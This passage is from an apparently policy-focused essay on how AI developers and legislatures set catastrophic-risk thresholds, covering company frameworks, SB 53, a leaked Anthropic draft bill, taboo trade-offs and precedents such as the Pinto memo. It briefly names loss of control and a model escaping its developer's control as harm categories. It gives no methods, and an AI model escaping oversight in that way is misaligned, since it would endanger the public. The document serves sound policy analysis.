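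But almost anyone might need an ambulance, whereas the benefits of AI may be less evenly spread. Suppose the 1,000 people saved all live in rich countries with a combined population of 1 billion, while the 200 deaths fall evenly on the world's 8 billion people. The other 7 billion would suffer 175 of the deaths and gain nothing. Spouge and colleagues list equity as a separate principle from overall benefit because a net benefit doesn't justify concentrating the risk on particular people.

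The conflict can be reversed when the benefit is economic growth. In Jones's first model, with γ at 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 2%, anyone who consumes less than about 86% of the American average would want AI to continue, and anyone richer would want it to stop. A rich country that halted AI to protect everybody would be imposing its caution on poorer people, who have more to gain.

The objection from restricted access seems stronger than the one from fairness, because it holds even if only the total matters. Consider three ways to handle the same model, again with invented numbers:

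| Form of release | Lives saved a year | Misuse deaths a year | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted users only | 900 | 10 | 890 |
| Public access | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

Public access easily meets a limit on net harm, but it is worse than vetted access because opening the model to everyone saves 100 more people but kills 190 more. Only the benefits that vetting would lose can justify public access. The Food and Drug Administration used similar reasoning for thalidomide, which had caused severe birth defects around the world. In 1998 it approved the drug for a complication of leprosy, but only through a tightly controlled distribution programme.

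Public access would be better than vetted access if vetting lost much more of the benefit. If vetted access saved only 500 people, public access would save 500 more and cause 190 more deaths. This could happen if most of the benefit came from ordinary people asking about their symptoms. Anterola and colleagues estimate how much harm each form of release would leave, but not how much benefit, so their figures can't show which form is best.

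Benefits are also easy to overstate. If a hospital could get the same diagnosis from an older model, that diagnosis is not a benefit of the new one, and a narrow program that reads scans may save lives without being useful to terrorists. Harms and benefits need the same baseline, because a company could otherwise make almost any release look good by comparing its model's harms with those of a rival's latest model and its benefits with a world without AI.

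Subtracting benefits from harms, even without bias, may not show whether an AI model saves lives overall. In Righetti's bioterrorism model, estimates of the added deaths range from about 1,050 to 270,000 a year. If the same AI were certain to save 12,000 lives a year, the net effect could range from about 11,000 lives saved to 258,000 lost. For harms this large, it is safer to set a limit on risk in advance, without subtracting benefits, much as nuclear law sets a minimum level of safety. Benefits would then affect only how much risk to accept below that limit.

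## How companies and laws set thresholds in practice

Judging whether a model's risk is acceptable, with or without counting its benefits, requires a stated limit on risk. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a framework with capability thresholds, and California, New York and the European Union have rules that call for such frameworks. Several of these documents state how severe a harm must be to count, but none gives a maximum acceptable probability for that harm or shows a calculation that derives a capability threshold from a tolerable level of harm.

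### What the companies have written

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the clearest figures. It defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningfully more help in making a known weapon than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches "Critical" if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or if it can make one without human help once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI will not release a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards.

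OpenAI's framework specifies a severity of harm but no probability. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it passes five tests, and the one closest to likelihood is whether anyone can identify a causal path from the model to severe harm. Such a path can exist even if hardly anyone would ever follow it. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, defends this approach in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), arguing that some harms are bad enough to justify including unlikely scenarios. That is a good reason to track a danger, but it doesn't help a company decide how much capability to allow.

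Google DeepMind's wording for cyberattacks, "additional expected harm at severe scale", is the closest to a risk threshold. Anterola and colleagues quote it from the September 2025 version. It gives no number, and "severe" could describe either the added expected harm or the attack itself. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a cyberattack that kills 10,000 people. The attack would certainly be severe, but few people would say the same of the added expected harm, which is ten deaths a year.

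In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), catastrophic risk refers to the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic deliberately avoids the numerical definitions found in law. The policy gives a benchmark for severity only in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. At that threshold, Anthropic thinks developers should make a strong argument that attackers will not become "significantly more likely" to cause such a catastrophe. This standard doesn't set a usable limit on the increase in probability, because no one knows the starting probability or how large an increase counts as significant.

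| Company document | Severity | Probability | Derived capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure ("meaningful" increase in risk) | None shown |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 | No figure ("severe scale") | No figure, though "expected harm" implies one | None shown |
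| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, July 2026 | No figure, but Covid-19 as a benchmark for novel weapons | No figure ("significantly more likely") | None shown |

The companies' thresholds do not all cover the same dangers. Anterola and colleagues point out that Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. An earlier version of its policy left open whether to set one, and Anthropic dropped the category in February 2026. They also note that a model could reach OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks without reaching Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm it adds.

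Companies agree more about biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* reports that, as of May 2025, the frameworks of six member companies had roughly the same core threshold. A model crosses it by significantly helping people with little expertise to obtain, make or use a biological weapon. The frameworks all described this help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum acknowledges that developers must use judgment to interpret these ambiguous words, which makes companies hard to compare. The companies also measured the help against different baselines. OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021, Anthropic with online resources from 2023, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available at the time. If public tools have improved a lot since 2021, the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Amazon's.

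### What the laws add

California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose such a risk. The law doesn't set those thresholds, and it uses the word "material" instead of specifying a probability.

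New York's RAISE Act uses the same two figures, according to Anterola and colleagues. The bill the state legislature first passed in 2025 set the number of people at 100.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must define risk tiers for the main dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The tiers must be measurable and based on a model's capabilities, and at least one must lie above what the model has reached. Companies must also estimate the probability and severity of harm, though they may do so in words rather than numbers. Each company writes its own rule for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but it must explain the rule and include a safety margin.

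| Law or code | Severity | Probability | Who sets the capability threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No figure ("foreseeable and material") | The company |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same two figures | No figure | The company |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure, but the company must estimate it | The company |

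OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European requirements. Its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. For casualties, the definition mentions only fatalities, whereas the Californian law also counts serious injuries. OpenAI says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control over AI, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the document does not give the estimates. OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

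OpenAI's two documents provide the best evidence that severity does not determine the thresholds. The upper two tiers for biological and chemical weapons in the newer document have the same wording as High and Critical in the older one. Yet severe harm starts at $1 billion in one document and at hundreds of billions in the other, a difference of at least 200-fold. If OpenAI had worked back from severity to capability, the thresholds should have differed too. Using the same thresholds may be reasonable, because a model that helps novices make weapons could plausibly cause harm on both scales, but then neither figure explains why the thresholds are where they are.

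### Why a severity alone sets no limit

A risk threshold must state how often accidents may happen, as well as how severe they must be to count. An accident on a full bus, on a ferry or in a stadium could kill more than 50 people, but governments allow all three because such accidents are rare enough.

The equation from the toy case shows what is missing. Let q be the highest tolerable yearly chance that a model adds of an attack that kills more than 50 people, and N the number of attempts a year. If every successful attack is that deadly and successes are rare, the model may raise an attacker's chance of success by at most:

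q ÷ N

The laws specify the 50 deaths but not q. The upper limits used in other industries give very different values for q. Britain's limit for transporting dangerous goods is 0.1 ÷ n, which for 50 deaths is 1 in 500 a year. The Dutch limit for industrial sites is 0.001 ÷ n², or 1 in 2.5 million a year. With 20 attempts a year, the British limit would allow a rise of 0.01 percentage points, and the Dutch limit only 0.000002 points.

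| Severity | Yearly limit, British formula | Yearly limit, Dutch formula | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths (California and New York) | 1 in 500 | 1 in 2.5 million | 5,000 |
| 2,000 deaths (OpenAI's "thousands", read as low as possible) | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 4 billion | 200,000 |

A company that names a larger disaster therefore leaves even more undecided. These limits apply to one community or one factory, so nobody should copy them for AI, but they show how much depends on the missing number.

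The severity figures still help determine which dangers a company must assess, and they give outsiders a shared meaning for "catastrophic", although agreement on that meaning is limited. The Frontier Model Forum found no standard figure among developers. It described large-scale economic damage as tens of billions of dollars, and it cites the British government's risk register, in which a catastrophic event is one that kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds.

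### Where the thresholds do contain numbers

The most precise thresholds concern AI that speeds up AI research, where a company can measure progress in its own laboratory. OpenAI would consider a model Critical if it produced a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustained that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is met if either its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress.

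In Anthropic's example, computing power grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which gives 9 × 9 = 81-fold growth.

OpenAI sets its threshold at a fivefold speed-up and Anthropic at a twofold one, although they measure from different baselines. Neither company ties its figure to an amount of harm. A twofold speed-up in a poorly secured laboratory might do far more harm than a fivefold one in a well-guarded laboratory.

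Even a numerical threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic has revised the wording of its doubling test twice since February 2026 and has said that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The original wording could also mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is much easier than doubling progress, so Anthropic ruled out that reading in April. In July it clarified that the threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, leaving the overall rate of progress unchanged, because the threshold is meant to detect self-reinforcing progress.

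### The technical case for judgment

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes risk thresholds as hard to use for now. AI developers lack the accident data that aviation regulators rely on, their models may fail in ways nobody has seen, and the effects depend on how people and institutions respond. Setting a risk limit also involves contested trade-offs, which the Forum thinks companies should discuss with governments and others. The Forum therefore regards capability thresholds as a compromise, since capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely related to it than the amount of computing used in training.

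In January 2024, OpenAI published a trial in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on tasks related to making a biological threat. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale, which was not statistically significant. OpenAI wrote that it was difficult to turn such results into a calibrated threshold for risk, because it was unclear how much extra access to information would be dangerous. A larger trial would have measured the gain in accuracy more precisely, but it would not have shown how many more attacks would succeed.

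In a post about its rewritten policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that pre-set capability levels, which were supposed to be the easier kind of threshold, had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported did not settle the matter.

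The same thing happened with AI research. In the log of changes to its policy, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The company's first policy had also included a sixfold buffer in training scale, meant to keep models from crossing a threshold between tests. Anthropic dropped the buffer in 2024 because the science of testing could not support such a precise margin.

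These admissions are credible, since Anthropic gains little by describing its own policy as hard to apply. They also weaken the Forum's argument. If companies can't tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, then capability thresholds have a smaller advantage over risk thresholds in ease of measurement than it seemed in 2025.

### When a model reaches the line

Both companies treat a model as having crossed a threshold if they can't rule out that it has. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model called Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

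This rule makes it less likely that a company will miss a dangerous model. But if tests can no longer clear any new model, the threshold stops distinguishing between models, and safety depends on whether the safeguards are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum treats the adequacy of safeguards as a separate threshold, which determines whether a company may release or keep training a model that has already crossed the first one.

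The missing probability matters most at this step. "Sufficiently minimize" has no definite meaning unless someone has stated how much risk may remain. The critical forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard very vague and says it is unclear what level of assurance would suffice. A risk limit would give at least a rough answer, like the 98.5% cut in added harm that Anterola and colleagues calculated for cybercrime.

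The 2025 framework did not yet specify safeguards for Critical models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August, as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds. The company may well write a better standard now that it knows more about such models, but it has to do so with a valuable model waiting for release. Koessler and colleagues wanted to avoid this situation by setting limits in advance.

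### Whether companies could state a tolerance now

Critics think companies could already be much more explicit. Anterola and colleagues object that companies chose their thresholds ad hoc, with little justification, and often check them with private tests that outsiders can't repeat. A company with a weak threshold can then claim to be as safe as its competitors, which pressures them to relax their own. Anterola and colleagues cite a review of 12 company policies by METR, a research group that tests AI models, which found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. They propose a minimum threshold for all companies, with a shared way to measure it.

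Established practice in other fields supports the critics. Ziosi and colleagues explain that an organisation usually decides how much risk is acceptable while planning, then analyses the risk and compares the two. They find that emerging practice in AI safety often departs from such methods, or may even undermine them. Companies that can't yet estimate deaths could begin with a yearly probability for a described scenario, as *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* suggests.

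Anthropic argues that fixed rules become outdated. It has stopped listing specific controls for future models because it found such lists too rigid, and instead recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. It also publishes a report every three to six months on the risk that remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic concedes that companies may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and would prefer outside bodies to judge these arguments.

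In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI gives this approach qualified support. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow, and it values the transparency of the new reports. But it notes that the reports still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose, and it worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

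The dispute confuses estimating how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, which requires data that nobody has, with choosing how likely a catastrophe may be. A company could choose that tolerance without any data on AI, much as American nuclear regulators adopted safety goals while their risk estimates were still poor. The Forum's point about missing data is a strong reason not to let a numerical tolerance decide a release automatically, but a weak reason not to publish one.

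OpenAI already estimates probabilities, so with little extra work it could publish them beside the highest probability it would accept. Outsiders could then see how far below its limit the company thinks the risk is. For biological weapons, where the estimates are hardest to check, a stated limit would mainly show how much risk the company was willing to take.

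## Why companies and governments avoid naming an acceptable number of deaths

A company that published how much harm it would accept could face the reaction Anthropic got in October 2026. On 16 October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block an AI model only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

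Many readers took this as permission to kill. Truthdig ran the headline *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026), and a post with 25,500 likes said that Anthropic could "kill 49 people" before anyone could legally stop it. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) reproduces the post and argues that the bill would let AI models carry a risk of killing dozens of people without penalty.

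### A trigger for government power and an accepted toll

A trigger is how large a danger must be before officials may use a particular power, while an accepted toll is how much harm they will allow. For example, American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, but laundering $9,000 is still a crime. The trigger in Anthropic's draft depends on predicted deaths, so the government could act before anyone died.

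Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, made part of this argument in a reply quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the threshold came from California law, did not absolve companies of liability and did not restrict the government's other tools. In the policy framework behind the bill, Anthropic (2026) had also written that obeying a federal law should not give companies immunity under state law. So the claim that companies could kill 49 people without penalty is wrong.

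The critics have a better argument about prevention. The draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. A federal judge would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving it available.

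Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) cautions that other legal routes might remain. Without them, a model likely to help someone kill 40 people could stay on sale until the attack, and the victims' families could sue afterwards. Fifty deaths would then be close to an accepted toll for the purpose of prevention, though not compensation.

The number is also a poor guide to how much harm the bill would allow. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk, which Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) quotes, counts only harm from a single incident. These invented cases assume that property damage stays below $1 billion:

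| What the model would probably cause | Expected deaths a year | Could the government seek a block? |
|---|---|---|
| One cyberattack that kills 60 people next month | 60 | Yes |
| One cyberattack that kills 40 people next month | 40 | No |
| 1,000 cyberattacks on hospitals that kill one person each | 1,000 | No |
| A 1% yearly chance of an engineered epidemic that kills 1 million | 10,000 | Only if a judge considers the risk "imminent" |

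The word "imminent" could therefore matter far more than the 50.

Cimino was right that the figure comes from California. But SB 53 uses it to determine which dangers a company must assess and report, while Anthropic's draft would use it to determine when the government may act. Setting the figure too high would reduce what companies have to assess and report under SB 53, but under Anthropic's draft it would leave officials unable to stop a dangerous model. Cimino accepted that it was probably time to re-evaluate the threshold, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the provisions on state law.

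### Taboo trade-offs

Psychologists have studied why people react so strongly to numbers like an acceptable death count. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) found that people respond with moral outrage when someone puts a price on a sacred value, which is something a community treats as too important to compare with money. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on saving a sick boy or on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of the administrator for deliberating at length, even if the boy was saved. When the choice was between two sick children, they thought better of an administrator who took a long time.

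Anyone who derives a capability threshold from tolerable harm has to deliberate at length about how many deaths to allow, and that deliberation can itself provoke outrage. The outrage can also extend to people who merely tolerate such thinking in others, according to a passage from the 2000 paper quoted in Bet On It's *Tetlock the Prophet*. A regulator who asked companies how many deaths they would accept might therefore share the blame.

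Refusing to compare can also make a decision easier. In *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, Hanselmann and Tanner argue from two experiments that sacred values can have this effect, because people who hold them rule out the trade-off instead of weighing it.

However, Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with these taboo trade-offs if someone presents them as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. A government might therefore meet less anger if it weighed deaths from AI misuse against deaths that AI prevents in hospitals rather than against company profits.

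The taboo cannot fully explain the October dispute either. California had put the same two figures into law a year earlier, and a House discussion draft used them too, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Neither seems to have prompted headlines about free kills. The October case differed because an AI company had proposed the number and because the number would limit the government.

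### What the Ford Pinto memo said

Companies also have a legal reason to avoid writing down how much harm they will tolerate. The usual example is the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. In the popular version of the story, Ford calculated that compensating burned customers would cost less than fixing the car.

The memo behind the story was about something else. Ford's engineers wrote it in 1973 for the federal road-safety regulator, to oppose a proposed rule on fuel leaks in cars that roll over. It covered the whole industry's yearly sales of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, and did not analyse the Pinto or rear-end collisions. The engineers estimated that the rule would prevent 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 vehicle fires:

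180 × $200,000 + 180 × $67,000 + 2,100 × $700 ≈ $49.5 million

They estimated the cost at $11 per vehicle:

12.5 million × $11 = $137.5 million

The $200,000 per death was the regulator's figure for what a road death cost society, not what Ford expected to pay in lawsuits.

Even so, the memo did argue that 180 lives a year were not worth $11 a vehicle, and that conclusion depended on the dollar value it put on a life. The US Department of Transportation now uses $13.7 million per life, which would value the deaths alone at about $2.5 billion. Complying with the rule would cost just under $1 billion in today's money, so it would easily pass the same cost-benefit test.

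The courts gave companies good reason to worry about such documents. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to Richard Grimshaw, who had been badly burned in a Ford Pinto at 13. The judge cut this to $3.5 million. The appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981, citing evidence that Ford had balanced "human lives and limbs against corporate profits" when it put off repairs.

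In a 1973 memo, a General Motors engineer multiplied 500 deaths a year in vehicle fires by $200,000 and divided the result by 41 million vehicles, getting a cost of about $2.40 per vehicle. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury that had seen the memo ordered the company to pay $4.9 billion to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. The judge reduced the award to about $1.2 billion.

The economist Kip Viscusi tested how almost 500 people eligible for jury service would punish a car company that had decided against a safety improvement. They tended to punish the company more if it had analysed costs and risks first, and using a higher value of life in the analysis did not protect it. This is perverse, because liability for negligence often depends on whether a precaution was worth its cost.

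An AI company's lawyers could therefore reasonably advise against publishing an acceptable number of deaths. But withholding the number gives limited protection, because a company that estimates the probability of a catastrophe and then releases the model has already created a document that plaintiffs could show a jury. Legal risk also does little to explain why governments avoid naming a number, since people can rarely sue them for choosing one safety standard over another.

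### Competition and the right to choose

If one company published a limit and its competitors did not, journalists and campaigners would hold only that company to a number. A strict limit might force it to delay a model while others released theirs, and a loose one would look callous. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it made the related argument that without shared rules, companies could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes.

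Competition is a good reason for a law that applies to every company. But it does not explain why existing laws leave out the probability, unless legislators fear that a strict limit would drive developers abroad or make their country fall behind.

A published limit could also embarrass a company whose leaders have said how dangerous they think AI is. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He was talking about AI in general, not one company's models, but it would be hard to name a limit the public would accept alongside that estimate.

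Companies may also doubt that the choice is theirs to make. People who never agreed to the risk would bear much of it, and their views on how much is acceptable will differ. According to the OECD's account of a workshop at the AI Action Summit, participants considered thresholds "laden with value judgements" and wanted governments, the public and civil society to help set them. Participants also warned that a precise probability can hide those judgments.

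The reaction to Anthropic's draft bill supports this concern. In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, Neely (2026) accepts that the trigger does not imply that smaller harms are acceptable, but objects to letting a regulated company write the first draft of its own test.

However, a company that has no right to choose for everyone has a reason to ask someone else to decide instead of deciding in private. It could publish its current limit as provisional and invite a regulator to replace it.

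### Where governments do name figures

The Department of Transportation's $13.7 million figure is a value of a statistical life, which measures what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Economists derive it mostly from wages. If workers want an extra $1,370 a year to accept an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of dying that year, employers pay 10,000 such workers a total of $13.7 million for one expected death.

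Officials use the figure as the most a safety rule should cost per death prevented. A rule that costs $1 billion a year is worthwhile if it prevents at least 73 deaths a year. If it would prevent only 50, officials may reject it, and the 50 people it would have saved each year will die. Rejecting the rule accepts those deaths as surely as a written limit would, but headlines don't describe them as deaths the government allowed.

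Even this indirect method can cause outrage. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency abandoned an alternative calculation that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults, after critics called it a "senior death discount".

The same agency has also named an acceptable risk outright, because the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled in 1987 that it must decide what risk from a toxic air pollutant was acceptable before it considered costs. In 1989 the agency decided that a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person was ordinarily acceptable. If a million people faced that risk, about 100 would get cancer, but a risk to one person sounds much milder than a number of victims. The figure in the nuclear Safety Goals also sounds milder because it is expressed as 0.1% of the risks that people already face.

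The Dutch and Hong Kong limits on industrial accidents go further by capping how often an accident may kill a given number of people. Governments can therefore name figures, at least for familiar industries and when an agency with legal authority sets them. Legislators could give an AI regulator the same duty that the court gave the Environmental Protection Agency.

### Figures for an AI catastrophe

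Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested that the chance of AI causing human extinction should be no more than about 1 in 100 million a year. With 8 billion people alive, that is 80 expected deaths a year, close to the 100 in the toy case. If spread evenly over 30 years, Amodei's 25% would be about 1% a year, nearly a million times Russell's limit, though Amodei's figure did not refer specifically to extinction.

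No test could show that a model's risk was below 1 in 100 million. The limit would work mainly by placing the burden of proof on developers, who would have to argue from the system's design that the risk was that low. Developers who could not do so would have to stop, which may be what supporters of the limit intend.

The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that the Manhattan Project would have stopped if the chance of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere had been more than about three in a million. With today's world population, that chance would equal 24,000 expected deaths, though from a single decision and not every year. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, later said that ignition was impossible and that probability had nothing to do with it. The bomb's designers could settle the question with known physics, but AI developers cannot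 yet settle questions about their systems' risks that way.

Other proposals allow much higher probabilities, but for smaller harms. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* allows a 10% yearly chance of damage to critical infrastructure, which is 10 million times Russell's figure.

Public opinion could help choose between such limits, but pollsters usually ask how worried people are, not what probability of catastrophe they would accept. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, 64% said superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Taken literally, "proven safe" means no risk, which few people demand of aircraft or medicines. Someone who would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and someone who would accept 1 in a billion could both be among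 that 64%.

Asking people to name an acceptable risk would have its own problems, since most have little feeling for the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. A survey could instead ask whether AI should be safer than flying or nuclear power, and by how much, but the answers would depend on which comparisons the survey offered.

### Whether silence accepts a number anyway

Suppose a company estimates that its new model has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing an epidemic that kills 1 million people. If it releases the model, it accepts 100 expected deaths a year. Keeping that figure private doesn't reduce the risk, but it does prevent others from objecting to the figure.

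This argument is convincing when the company has made an estimate. If nobody has made one, people still face some risk, but no one has accepted a particular amount of it. About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024, and no legislature chose that number or would have voted for it. The deaths resulted from thousands of separate decisions about speed limits, car design and policing.

However, separate decisions made without a common figure tend to be inconsistent, and people can die as a result. Tammy Tengs and John Graham compared 185 ways of preventing deaths in the United States and estimated in 1996 that spending the same money on the most effective ones could save about 60,000 more people a year. An AI company could misdirect its safety budget in the same way.

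The best reason not to state a limit is that it may change how people behave. A company allowed 100 expected deaths may see no reason to get down to ten, and lobbyists will try to raise the number. British nuclear law addresses the first problem by requiring operators to keep reducing risk until the cost of further reductions is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

Sweden found another way to state a number without seeming to approve of it. In 1997 its parliament adopted a long-term goal of no deaths or serious injuries on the roads, and the government has since set interim targets, such as no more than 220 deaths in 2020. That target allowed for some deaths, but it also committed the government to reducing them. A limit on AI risk could fall over time in the same way, but a regulator would have to estimate whether the risk of a catastrophe was falling, whereas Sweden can count its road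 deaths each year.
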